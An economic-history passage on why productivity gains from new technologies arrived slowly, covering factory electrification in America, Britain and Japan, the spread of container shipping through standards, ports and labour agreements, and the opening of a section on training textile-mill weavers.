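Unlike farmers, who could spread fertiliser on their existing fields, manufacturers often had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit of electricity. Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, but American manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s, about forty years later. The usual explanation is that owners kept their old factories as long as they still worked, and that electricity made little difference until owners built new factories with a different design. Recent studies of counties and individual mills have found much quicker gains, which casts doubt on part of this explanation.

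### From line shafts to separate motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes four ways of getting power to machines. In the oldest, a single steam engine or waterwheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to the machines, and other belts ran through holes in the floors to reach the next storey. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. Turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

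The shafts also restricted the factory's layout. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to them, even when this didn't suit the order of the work. Longer shafts wasted more power, so it made sense to stack several floors close to the engine rather than spread one floor over a large site.

At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with an electric motor and left the shafts, belts and the rest of the factory as they were. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms with power from a dam upriver. This arrangement, called electric line shaft drive, let factories use cheap power from a distance. It also suited small workshops, because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. Large factories, however, could usually still get cheaper power from their own steam engines in 1891. A few old plants kept this arrangement until the 1960s.

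In the 1890s, some manufacturers began to divide the long shafts into short ones, each with its own motor and group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors for 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor. With this arrangement, called group drive, managers could shut down one department while the others kept running, and a breakdown stopped only one group. Because belts no longer had to pass through walls and floors, departments could occupy separate wings or fireproof rooms, and many firms paid less for fire insurance as a result.

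Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so even the largest of these savings lowered total cost by less than 1 per cent. Electricity could not have changed manufacturing through coal savings alone.

The last arrangement, unit drive, gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts altogether. Under group drive, machines still had to line up along a shaft, and a group ran most efficiently if its machines had similar speeds and steady loads. With unit drive, manufacturers could put each machine wherever the sequence of work required. They no longer had to keep shafts short or build walls and roofs strong enough to carry them. They could put up light, single-storey buildings in which materials moved from one end to the other without doubling back. The clear space overhead also left room for travelling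 cranes and better lighting.

In 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told engineers that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. S. M. Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. Both men were enthusiasts, and nobody had compared the factories they described with similar ones that kept steam. But their remarks show that leading engineers understood the main advantage of unit drive about twenty years before most factories had it.

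### When productivity rose

Unit drive cost more to install than group drive. The machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor needs only enough capacity for their average load plus a margin. With unit drive, each motor must handle its own machine's peak, and the motors' total capacity was often five to seven times as large. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, cite a 1923 study of Japanese spinning mills in which the equipment for unit drive cost 10 to 27 per cent more. That comparison excludes the savings from a lighter building, which only a firm with a new factory could make.

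Manufacturers also needed machines suited to electric motors. In 1901, toolmakers still designed most machine tools for belts. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their range for separate motors, but a 1928 textbook described built-in motors as only a trend. The cheapest and most reliable motors ran on alternating current and could not easily change speed. They became more useful as manufacturers switched to specialised machines that did one job at a nearly constant speed.

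Nobody counted how many factories used each arrangement, but Devine concludes from the engineering literature, the design of machines and the supply of electricity that unit drive became the most common only after the First World War. Factories' power capacity also began to grow much faster than their capital around 1920, as one would expect if they were installing many separate motors.

Steam engines provided about 80 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery around 1900. The table shows how quickly electric motors replaced them, along with two measures of productivity in American manufacturing.

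| Year | Electric share of drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | less than 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

About two-thirds of the switch to electricity shown here happened before 1919, while output per hour grew slowly and output per unit of capital fell. Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturers raised output by 64 per cent with 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital. David and Wright put the rise in manufacturing TFP over the decade at 76 per cent, though the annual rate they give, 5.3 per cent, compounds to 68 per cent. TFP had hardly grown in the previous decade.

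This timing suggests that how factories used electricity mattered more than how much they had, but other things also changed in the 1920s, so it is not proof.

### Why owners kept their old factories

The explanation most economists cite comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), which used the example of electricity to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. David and Wright later wrote that electrification was slow before the 1920s largely because it did not pay to replace factories that still worked.

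Their argument relies on a standard rule for replacing equipment. As with American waterwheels, the owner cannot recover what the old plant cost, so only its running cost counts. The new plant has a running cost too, but the owner must also pay for the plant itself. If K is its price, r the interest rate and d the share of its value that it loses each year, the owner should scrap the old plant when

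running cost of old plant > running cost of new plant + (r + d) × K

Suppose an old steam-powered mill costs $100,000 a year to run, leaving out raw materials. An electric mill with the same output would cost $85,000 a year to run and $200,000 to build. Interest at 5 per cent and wear at 5 per cent of the construction cost would together add $20,000 a year, bringing the new mill's full annual cost to $105,000. The owner should therefore keep the old mill, even though the new one would be cheaper to run.

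A new firm has to pay for a building whether it chooses steam or electricity. If a new steam mill would cost $180,000 to build, its full cost would be $118,000 a year, so the firm should choose electricity. It can therefore make sense for new firms to build electric mills even when established firms are right to keep steam.

The decision changes if wages rise. The table assumes that wages make up $60,000 of the old mill's running cost and $45,000 of the new mill's, and that other prices stay the same.

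| Yearly cost | Old mill | New mill | Old mill, wages up 50% | New mill, wages up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 | $67,500 |
| Power, repairs and other running costs | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Interest and wear | – | $20,000 | – | $20,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $105,000 | $130,000 | $127,500 |

The higher wages make it worth scrapping the old mill. At the original wages, a $6,000 rise in the old mill's repair bills or a $6,000 cut in the new mill's electricity bill would have had the same effect.

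The rule also helps explain why many factories installed motors without changing their layout. Adding a few motors to an old building cost much less than replacing it, so group drive could be profitable even where a new factory would not be. But once the old factory had been improved, its owner had less reason to build a new one.

Learning can delay replacement further. In *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe (2007) emphasise the time that staff in new plants need to learn a new technology. Staff in an old mill may have had decades to learn to run it well. Suppose the new mill in the example loses $30,000 through mistakes and stoppages before its staff are equally skilled. This loss is in effect part of the mill's price, and at 10 per cent it adds $3,000 a year. At the higher wages, the full cost of the new mill would then be $130,500, so the owner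 should still keep the old one a little longer. Early mistakes would also lower measured productivity in the years when many new plants were opening.

### What changed after 1914

Old plant may have been the main obstacle to electrification. David and Wright give two main reasons why so many firms overcame it in the same decade: cheaper electricity and more expensive labour.

From about 1914 to 1917, the price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially compared with other prices. Large steam turbines had made power stations cheaper per unit of output, but only if the stations had enough customers. State governments took over regulation from towns, which made it easier for utilities to connect their networks and attract investors. Factories generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 per cent. Some utilities also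 offered advice, and from 1905 Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and the engineers to install them.

The war stopped mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, and legislation in the early 1920s kept it low. After 1920, industrial wages relative to the general price level were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier. As in the example, higher wages gave owners more reason to build factories that used less labour. Employers also kept workers longer and became more selective in hiring, which suited factories where one careless person could hold up the whole flow of work.

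The surge was so widespread that a few unrelated inventions could hardly have produced it, and this is David and Wright's best evidence for such general causes. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. Output per unit of capital rose in 15 of 17 groups in the 1920s, after falling in all 17 between 1899 and 1909, and it tended to rise more in industries that were electrifying faster.

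Using growth accounting, David and others attribute only a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing total factor productivity in the 1920s to electrification. Ford's moving assembly line also spread widely in that decade. Separate motors suited it well, but Ford's own plant used both group and unit drive.

Britain and Japan went through similar changes, so David and Wright compare the three countries. The table gives their figures for yearly TFP growth in manufacturing.

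| Country | Earlier period | Fastest period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | just under 2% (1929–37) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–37) | – |

Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before. By the end of the 1930s, its factories were about as electrified as American ones. This fits the view that firms were waiting for cheap power from utilities. But electrification raised productivity much less in Britain than in the United States, even though inflation-adjusted labour costs per unit of output had risen at almost the same rate in both countries between 1913 and 1924. High wages and electricity were therefore not enough to produce gains as large as the American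 ones. David and Wright suggest that American high schools had produced more workers who could easily learn new routines. Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency for much of the 1920s, which would have discouraged investment in new factories.

Japan had less steam-powered plant to replace, and by 1930 it had gone further than the United States in switching to electricity. Small electric motors allowed many small weaving workshops to mechanise for the first time. This supports the argument that old plant slowed electrification. But Japan's electrified spinning mills also used mainly group drive until the mid-1920s, when domestic manufacturers began making more of the small motors that unit drive required. If unit drive spread no sooner in a country with less old plant, old plant cannot have been the only reason it spread slowly.

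### Early gains near hydropower

The working paper *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020, revised 2024) challenges the idea that electricity took decades to raise productivity. It suggests that most factories gained little at first because electricity was too expensive or unavailable, and that factories with cheap electricity gained quickly.

To test this, they used the fact that early utilities could not send power far at a reasonable cost. Hydroelectric stations produced the cheapest electricity, so a factory near one had an advantage, especially if its industry used a lot of power. The researchers combined American census figures for 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. For each later census year, they estimated

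growth in output per worker since 1890 = γ × (energy use × nearness) + industry effect + county effect

Energy use is the industry's national horsepower per unit of output in 1890, before electric motors were common in factories. Nearness is 1 if there was a large hydroelectric station within 70 km of the county's centre and 0 otherwise. The number of interest is γ, the extra growth in energy-intensive industries near hydropower.

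Suppose output per worker grew by 50 per cent in flour mills near a dam and by 40 per cent in flour mills elsewhere. The difference might be due to electricity, or the counties near the dam might have been booming in general. If output per worker in an industry that uses little power grew by 40 per cent in both places, a general boom is less likely, and the method attributes the extra 10 points to cheap electricity.

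Fiszbein and colleagues compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power use with one at the 25th. Near hydropower, the more power-intensive industry's productivity had grown by an extra 4 per cent by 1900 and an extra 10 or 11 per cent by 1920, and the gap then stayed about the same until 1940. They found no such gap in 1880.

Within about ten years, these industries were also using more capital per worker and employing fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled production workers. They also had a wider range of occupations. The paper gives examples of rapid change in single industries too. Printers already got most of their power from electricity by 1900, and much of the industry soon moved to unit drive. For a cotton mill that opened in Columbia, South Carolina, in 1894, General Electric designed motors at least six times as powerful as any it had made before. Customers with cheap power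 nearby could evidently get the equipment they needed without waiting decades.

The date of 1900 is the least certain part of the result. Less than 5 per cent of factory drive capacity was electric in 1899, and the map of hydroelectric stations dates from 1912, after utilities had built many new ones. Estimates using a list of stations from 1900 instead were much noisier and showed clear gains only by 1920.

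The estimated effect of electricity also seems too large, even allowing for better layouts, because energy was such a small part of costs. For 1920, the estimate is that 1 per cent more electric horsepower per unit of output raised output per worker by 1.5 per cent. Hydropower may have helped industries that used a lot of power in some other way, or the estimate may be imprecise. The census recorded workers' occupations but not the position of their machines, so the changes in staff show that firms were reorganising, but not that they had adopted unit drive or a new layout.

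### North Carolina's cotton mills

Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, followed individual factories, which is rare because the original American census returns for this period no longer exist. He used North Carolina labour department reports published between 1905 and 1926, which cover 714 cotton mills. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926, while the share using steam fell from 82 per cent to 17 per cent.

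Well-managed firms might have been both more productive and quicker to adopt electricity, so Damron compared each mill with its own earlier record, allowing for changes that affected all mills in the same year. Switching to electricity raised output per worker by about 10 per cent and TFP by about 9 per cent. The mills installed more horsepower and more spindles per worker, but this accounted for little of the gain. They did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth and yarn. Damron concludes that the gain probably came from arranging the machines better, although he had no records of their layout.

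Mills that used only electricity produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills that used none. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1 per cent more, which could easily be chance. This fits David and Wright's claim that old equipment limited the benefits of electricity. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because Damron compared different mills rather than the same mill before and after, and the all-electric mills may have been newer and better in other ways.

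The timing of the switch also fits the replacement rule. Water-powered mills switched later than steam-powered ones, as the rule predicts, because a waterwheel costs very little to run once installed. Almost all new mills adopted electricity after 1915, earlier than the industry as a whole. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use it. Three of these had taken over an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. In 1929, cotton mills in North Carolina, where the industry was young, bought 77 per cent of their power from utilities, compared with 41 per cent in Massachusetts, where many mills were older.

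In other North Carolina industries, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric station were more likely to use electricity. Corporations were more likely to use it than individual owners, mostly because they had more capital. Some owners who would have gained from a new electric factory probably could not afford one.

The reports gave the value of output only from 1912, so Damron's productivity figures come from mills that switched between 1912 and 1926. By then, motors were better and other firms had shown how to use them. His results are evidence against very long learning periods in those years, but a mill that switched in 1895 may have had a harder time.

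### How gains could be fast locally and slow nationally

As with steam, electricity's effect on national productivity depended on how many factories used it. A 10 per cent gain in factories that produce 5 per cent of national output raises the total by only 0.5 per cent. Fiszbein and colleagues found that local and national gains differed in timing. When they compared industries without considering location, the gains from electricity appeared in 1930, much as in earlier research. The gains appeared decades sooner when they also considered which factories were close to hydropower.

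By the same arithmetic, quick local gains cannot explain the productivity growth of the 1920s. The electric share of drive capacity rose by 25 percentage points in that decade. If each factory that switched gained 10 per cent, national productivity would have risen by only about 2.5 per cent, but it actually rose by around 70 per cent. Some of the rest may have come from factories that already had electricity and moved from group to unit drive, a change that the electric share does not measure. Much of it must have had other causes, such as assembly lines and changes in the workforce.

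We also cannot learn much about the 1920s surge from Fiszbein and colleagues' method, because their industry and county effects remove any improvement that all industries and places shared, and almost every industry took part in the surge. Their results for 1900 and 1920 can therefore be correct without contradicting David and Wright's account of the following decade.

These findings weaken the common claim that electricity was slow to raise productivity because manufacturers needed decades to learn how to reorganise. Where power was cheap, firms seem to have changed their workforce and raised output within about ten years. The high price and limited reach of electricity were probably the main obstacles in much of the country before 1914. Old plant was a second obstacle, and Damron's evidence for it is good. It lasted longer because an owner with cheap electricity could still be right to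 keep a working mill.

More research could have shortened this delay. By 1895, about 10 per cent of American manufacturing patents mentioned electricity, but utilities still could not send power cheaply over long distances. Better transmission would have let more factories benefit sooner. It would have helped less at a Massachusetts mill with a good waterwheel, whose owner had little reason to rebuild until the old plant wore out or labour became more expensive.

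## Standards, ports and labour agreements: container shipping

Container shipping required more cooperation than electric motors, which a mill owner could install without anyone else's agreement. The metal box was simple, but a shipping line that used it needed ports with cranes to lift it, lorries and trains to carry it inland, and dockworkers willing to handle it. According to Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller's *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (2015), American, British and French railways experimented with sealed boxes before the Second World War, but the docks lacked suitable cranes and the unions resisted changes in their work.

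Containers took several decades after those experiments to affect trade. The first modern container voyage was in 1956. Containers entered international trade ten years later, and about fifteen years after the voyage they carried most of the suitable cargo on the busiest routes. *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* (2024) gives the dates of the first international services in the table.

| Year | Step |
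|---|---|
| 1956 | The Ideal X carries containers from Newark to Houston |
| 1958 | Matson starts a service from California to Hawaii; American companies begin talks on a standard box |
| 1959 | First crane built for containers |
| 1960 | Employers and dockworkers on the US West Coast agree terms for mechanisation |
| 1961 | A US agency adopts standard sizes |
| 1964–65 | The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopts sizes, then rules for strength and lifting |
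| 1966 | Services begin across the Atlantic |
| 1967 | Services begin across the Pacific |
| 1971 | Ships carrying only containers begin running between Asia and Europe |

### Loading a ship before and after 1956

A typical ocean-going ship of the 1950s carried about 200,000 separate crates, bags, barrels and bales, according to *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time* (Levinson, 2017). Workers moved each item from a lorry or railway wagon into a warehouse, then out to the dock and on to a pallet. A winch lowered the pallet into the hold, where other workers unloaded and stowed the items one by one. Workers at the destination port reversed the process. Ships using this method, called break-bulk, often spent two-thirds of their time in port, and moving goods across an ocean often cost 15 or 20 per cent of the goods' value.

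Malcom McLean, who owned a large American trucking company, wanted to avoid traffic jams on East Coast roads. He first thought of driving whole trailers on to ships, but their wheels would have wasted space, and trailer bodies without wheels could be stacked. On 26 April 1956, a crane at Newark lifted 58 of these bodies on to the deck of the Ideal X, a converted tanker, which reached Houston five days later.

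Writers usually put the cost of loading the Ideal X for this voyage at 15.8 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 a ton for loose cargo on a medium-sized ship, a saving of 97 per cent. Both figures appear in Levinson's book *The Box* (2006), as quoted in The Objective Standard. The lower one is an estimate by McLean's own experts, and Levinson said in the BackStory interview *Inside the Box* that McLean used the comparison to help persuade people that containers would work.

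Even if the estimate is accurate, it covers only loading and leaves out the cost of the boxes and the converted ship, of packing and unpacking the boxes, and of transport at both ends. *Cargo Ship Loading*, a study of American ports, found that break-bulk loading was running below its capability, so part of the saving was possible without containers. Rosenstein (2000), in *The Rise of Maritime Containerization in the Port of Oakland*, says handling costs fell to less than a sixth of their old level, which is consistent with McLean's figure but also with a much smaller saving.

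Bernhofen and colleagues cite a 1964 estimate of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France. Port costs were 49 per cent of the total, the ocean voyage 24 per cent, and land transport 27 per cent. If containers had cut all port costs by 97 per cent and changed nothing else, the total would have fallen by 47 per cent, and a cut of five-sixths would have reduced it by 41 per cent. The U.S. Department of Agriculture compared actual shipments with and without containers and found that delays elsewhere in the journey usually cancelled out the time containers saved. McLean's saving was real, but shippers could get most of the benefit only if the rest of the journey changed too.

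### Agreeing on a box

Each company that followed McLean chose a box to suit its own cargo. In the Australian National Maritime Museum's *setting the standard* (2018), Levinson lists McLean's first boxes as 33 feet long, Matson's as 24 feet, and those of the Australian ship Kooringa as 16 feet 8 inches. McLean's company, later called Sea-Land, soon moved to 35 feet, the longest that American highways allowed. Some boxes had slots for forklifts, others eyes for hooks, and others special fittings at the corners. A factory that packed its goods into one line's box might have to wait for that line's next ship and could send them only to the ports the line served.

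Game theorists call this kind of choice a coordination game, because each player does better by matching the others. Suppose two lines are choosing between 24-foot and 35-foot boxes. Line A's cargo suits the longer box and Line B's suits the shorter one. The table gives hypothetical yearly profits in millions of dollars.

| | B uses 24-foot boxes | B uses 35-foot boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A uses 24-foot boxes | A earns 6, B earns 8 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |
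| A uses 35-foot boxes | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 8, B earns 6 |

If both lines use the same size, neither gains by changing alone. When both use 24-foot boxes, for example, A would earn 3 instead of 6 if it went back to 35 feet. But A would rather agree on 35 feet and B on 24, so each has a reason to hold out for its preferred size. While both hold out, each earns only 3.

A line that has not yet bought any boxes can also wait. Suppose A expects an agreement in three years and thinks the two sizes are equally likely to win. If it bought 35-foot boxes now, it would earn $3 million a year, or $9 million before the agreement. If the 24-foot box then won, A would have to spend $24 million on new boxes and on refitting its ships and cranes. At even odds, the expected cost is $12 million, more than the $9 million it would earn, so A should wait. B would make the same calculation, and neither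 would invest. Going first is worthwhile only if a line is more than 62.5 per cent sure that its own size will win, or if it can manage without anyone else's boxes.

Sea-Land and Matson could run container services on their own between the American mainland and Puerto Rico, Alaska or Hawaii. This helps explain why containers were well established on those routes by the early 1960s but not in international trade.

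In the late 1950s the US Navy began pressing for a common container size, because it might need to use commercial ships in a war. In 1961 the Federal Maritime Board adopted standard container lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, none of which matched the boxes that Sea-Land and Matson were using. The Board announced that only container ships designed for these sizes could receive government construction subsidies, which gave later investors a reason to choose the standard even if another size suited them better.

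Some carriers did not want a standard container. The New York Central Railroad used its own design so that customers could not send their freight by the rival Pennsylvania Railroad. Using the same design as its competitors could lower such a company's profits, so better information about the benefits of a standard would not have persuaded it.

International talks took several more years. Engineers argued over details such as the thickness of the end walls, which mattered to railways but not to shipping lines. The ISO adopted the American lengths and a few smaller European sizes in 1964, and rules for strength and lifting in 1965, according to Bernhofen and colleagues. Levinson puts the end of the bargaining in 1966. The negotiators agreed on the corner fittings only after McLean let everyone use his patents for free. Leasing companies then bought more boxes, since any line could rent them,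 and shippers no longer had to own containers.

International container services began within about a year of the ISO standards, which suggests that many shipping lines had been waiting for them. But Sea-Land crossed the Atlantic in 1966 with its own 35-foot containers, so a large company could run an international service without the standards. The standards probably mattered more to the companies that followed.

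### Cranes, ships, ports and railways

The first crane built for containers started work in January 1959. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times the average for a gang of dockworkers. Faster loading made bigger ships worthwhile, because they no longer had to spend weeks in port. Bigger ships needed deeper berths, and containers needed open land for stacking, which the old piers of Manhattan and San Francisco did not have.

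Ports had to make these investments before they knew how much traffic would come. New York and London were reluctant at first, so shipping lines often went to small ports and paid for their own cranes. Many experts thought containers would serve only a small part of the market. Forecasts in the 1960s generally assumed that trade would follow its existing trend and that containers would gradually take over the cargo. Some of the hesitation came from a lack of knowledge, since few people foresaw how much new trade cheap shipping would create. But even with more research, a port could not have known which of its neighbours would also build a terminal.

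The Vietnam War created some guaranteed demand, as the Army's orders had for penicillin. In 1967 McLean won a contract to carry American military supplies across the Pacific. The government paid for the round trip, so his ships could bring back Japanese televisions and stereos at little extra cost.

Once ports had built terminals, the changes came quickly. The consultants McKinsey compared cargo handling in Britain and western Europe before containers and about five years after their arrival. Bernhofen and colleagues give these results:

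| Measure | 1965 | 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo handled per hour of dock labour | 1.7 tons | 30 tons |
| European ports loading ships for Australia | 11 | 3 |
| Insurance per ton, Australia–Europe | £0.24 | £0.04 |
| Cost of capital tied up in transit per ton, Hamburg–Sydney | £2 | £1 |

The first row may be more representative of the best terminals than of the whole industry. Marine Link, citing research by Matson, gives 0.627 tons per hour of labour in 1959 and 4,234 tons in 1976. The second figure is probably a misprint for 4.234. If so, productivity rose nearly sevenfold, compared with almost eighteenfold in McKinsey's figures.

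Railways also adapted quickly. In 1967, eleven European countries formed a joint company, Intercontainer, to keep their railways from losing inland traffic. By 1972, a single service from the Far East was running trains between a British port and six inland terminals. Landlocked Austria and Switzerland got their first container terminals in 1968, at about the same time as France and Italy.

Containers also changed who could enter the shipping business. *Unified Container Shipping Industry Data From 1966* (2022) explains that a new line no longer needed experts in stacking loose cargo but needed much more money for ships and terminals.

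### Rules that set prices by commodity

American freight regulation treated road, rail and sea transport as separate businesses. Trucking companies could not own shipping lines, so McLean had to sell his profitable trucking company in 1955 before he could test his idea. He also needed approval from the Coast Guard, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the American Bureau of Shipping, according to The New York Review of Books.

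Prices were a longer-lasting problem. The Commission regulated most rail and road freight rates, which usually depended on the type of cargo. Groups of shipping lines called conferences set ocean rates in a similar way. But moving a sealed box costs about the same whether it holds shoes or machine parts of the same weight. In 1931 the Commission had ruled that railways had to charge at least the rate for the most expensive commodity in a container. The ruling removed much of the benefit of packing different goods together and held back the railways' early container services.

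Suppose it costs a railway $100 to carry a ten-ton box. The regulated rate is $10 a ton for tinned food and $25 a ton for clothing. A customer who packs nine tons of food and one of clothing would pay $115 if the railway charged for each separately. Under the 1931 rule, the customer would pay at least $250, the clothing rate for all ten tons. Sending the goods loose would be cheaper for the customer, even though loose goods cost more to handle.

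Congress relaxed controls on road and rail rates in 1980. A 1984 law made it easier for shipping lines to sign contracts with individual customers and to quote one price for a whole journey by land and sea. Containers had by then been crossing the Atlantic for 18 years, so price rules did not stop containers from spreading, but they probably delayed some of the savings.

### Agreements with dockworkers

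Dockworkers had good reason to oppose containers. Rosenstein reports that containers could cut the labour a ship needed from three gangs of 26 men for more than a week to only eight men, often for one eight-hour shift.

On the West Coast, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union negotiated over mechanisation rather than fighting it. Harry Bridges, its president, believed that machines would come anyway and that his members should get a share of the savings. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, employers could bring in machines, use smaller gangs and drop rules that required unnecessary handling. In return, they promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers, guaranteed them a minimum income if mechanisation reduced their hours, and helped older men retire early. Employers paid about $5 million a year for this.

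The agreement worked because mechanisation saved employers more than the guarantees cost them. It was also easier to keep because trade growth in the 1960s brought so much cargo that employers hardly had to draw on the income guarantee. But casual workers had less protection, and disputes over issues such as who should pack containers led to a strike in 1971 and 1972 that closed the West Coast ports for more than four months in all.

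Bargaining took longer elsewhere. New York's dockworkers had loaded McLean's first ships, but their union then fought for years over the size of work gangs and over containers filled away from the docks. After a strike in early 1965, they accepted smaller gangs in exchange for a guaranteed yearly income. At Tilbury, east of London, dockers refused to handle most container traffic at a new terminal from 1968 to 1970, and much of the trade went to Felixstowe and to ports across the North Sea.

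The effect of these disputes on where containers went is clearer than their effect on when container shipping arrived. Sea-Land operated from Newark for years before New York had a lasting settlement, and a ban at one port could send ships to another. The American agreements came at about the same time as the international standards, so it is hard to tell which did more to open the Atlantic to containers in 1966.

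### How much trade containers created

Containers spread quickly within a country once it had the equipment. Bernhofen and colleagues estimate that containers carried 20 per cent of the British seaborne trade suitable for them in 1967 and about 80 per cent in 1973. Japan's share rose from 20 per cent in 1970 to more than 80 per cent by the late 1970s. Of the 157 countries in their data, 122 handled their first containers between 1966 and 1983, and the other 35 still had no container ports or railway terminals in 1990.

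To measure the effect on trade, Bernhofen and colleagues recorded the year in which each country first used such a port or terminal. They then examined trade between pairs of countries in about 500 groups of products from 1962 to 1990, mostly at five-year intervals. In simplified form, they estimated

growth in trade = β × (both countries now have containers) + γ × (both have containers and the product fits in one) + effects of trade policy, country and product

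The first number, β, comes from comparing pairs that adopted containers at different times, and the second, γ, from comparing products. In 1968, German engineers published a list of goods suitable for containers. If containers raised trade, they should have raised it more for those goods than for unsuitable ones such as heavy machinery.

| Estimated effect on trade | Pairs of rich countries | All pairs |
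|---|---|---|
| Both countries adopt: first five years | +168% | +271% |
| Both countries adopt: total after 15 years | +1,240% | +900% |
| Suitable products compared with others | +17% | +14% |

An increase of 1,240 per cent means that trade became more than 13 times as large, but world trade grew only about sevenfold from all causes between the early 1960s and 1990. The 1,240 per cent figure therefore cannot be the contribution of containers to world trade. The two figures are still compatible, because the first compares pairs of countries with and without containers and gives small trade flows as much weight as large ones.

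The estimate also depends on few comparisons. Among the 22 rich countries, only the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had containers by 1967, and all the others except Iceland had them by 1972. Of the 231 possible pairs, six had containers at both ends by 1967 and 204 more did by 1972. The estimate relies heavily on how trade among the four early countries differed from the rest, and those four may have had other reasons to trade more. For all countries together, Bernhofen and colleagues found that trade was already growing faster in the five years before both partners adopted containers. They accept that the larger estimates may not show cause and effect.

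The comparison between products is more convincing because its main results show no such difference before adoption. Among rich countries, trade in suitable products gained 17 per cent over trade in the others in the first five years. Across all countries, the gain was 14 per cent and came between five and fifteen years after adoption. These estimates leave out any benefit that all goods shared, such as less crowded ports, so they may be too low. When the researchers removed products classed as unsuitable that later travelled in containers, the gain among rich countries rose to 85 per cent over ten years. In that version, though, trade in the suitable products was already growing faster before containers arrived, so the larger figure is less reliable.

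Poorer countries seem to have gained less over time. After the first five years, trade between rich countries grew by a further factor of five over the next ten years, compared with a factor of 2.7 for all pairs of countries. Bernhofen and colleagues suggest that many developing countries lacked the factories, roads and railways to make full use of their container ports. They found photographs of containers arriving on modified rowing boats in the Comoros, an island country with no container port.

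### Tariffs and freight costs

Industrial countries agreed large tariff cuts in 1967 and introduced them between 1968 and 1972, just as most of them adopted containers. The study partly separates the two effects by removing any change that affected all of a country's trade at once, including a tariff cut offered equally to every partner. It also allows for free-trade agreements and for membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main international trade treaty. It estimates that, among rich countries, a free-trade agreement raised trade by 68 per cent over 15 years and joint GATT membership by 194 per cent, far less than the 1,240 per cent for containers.

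That comparison probably exaggerates the importance of containers. The study records only whether countries belonged to an agreement, not how high their tariffs were. West Germany and the Netherlands, for example, belonged to the European Economic Community throughout the period but removed the last tariffs between them only in 1968. Some countries may also have cut tariffs more on manufactured goods that fitted in containers than on other goods, which would affect the comparison between products. The estimates separate the effect of containers from that of general tariff cuts fairly well, but not from that of cuts on particular products or between particular partners.

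Studies of freight costs generally find that containers had a smaller effect. Scott Baier and Jeffrey Bergstrand found in 2001 that lower tariffs explained more than three times as much of the trade growth among industrial countries from the late 1950s to the late 1980s as lower transport costs did. In 2007 David Hummels found that ocean freight rates rose between 1974 and 1984, because more expensive fuel cancelled out the savings from containers. In a 2008 study of port efficiency, Bruce Blonigen and Wesley Wilson estimated that raising the share of trade in containers by 1 per cent lowered shipping costs by only 0.05 per cent.

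These results are hard to reconcile with the popular claim, repeated in the Los Angeles Times' *A Gamble That Changed the World*, that shipping fell from 15 per cent of retail value to less than 1 per cent. Goods have become more valuable for their weight, so shipping's share of the price could fall even if freight rates did not. But ocean freight rates leave out much of what containers improved, including inland handling, theft and transit time. Containers cut the journey between Europe and Australia from 70 days to 34.

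## Training a skilled workforce: textile mills

Unlike container lines, which needed the consent of dockworkers, textile mills had willing workers, but these workers did not yet know how to use the machines well. An American mill could buy a power loom for about $75 in the 1830s and start it the same day. A weaver took months to learn to run several looms at once, and the industry took decades to work out how many looms one person could manage and how to organise a mill. According to Invention & Technology, British inventors had solved the basic problems of the power loom by 1788. Yet the mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, did not give weavers a third loom until 1842.

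### What a weaver had to learn

A power loom wove automatically but often stopped. About every seven minutes the shuttle ran out of thread and the weaver had to replace it. She also tied broken threads and dealt with jammed shuttles, which could break hundreds of threads at once. Bessen (2008) explains in *More Machines or Better Machines?* that a loom capable of four yards of cloth an hour makes only three if it runs 75 per cent of the time. A new weaver might keep it running only 20 per cent of the time, because she worked slowly, caused faults and noticed them late.

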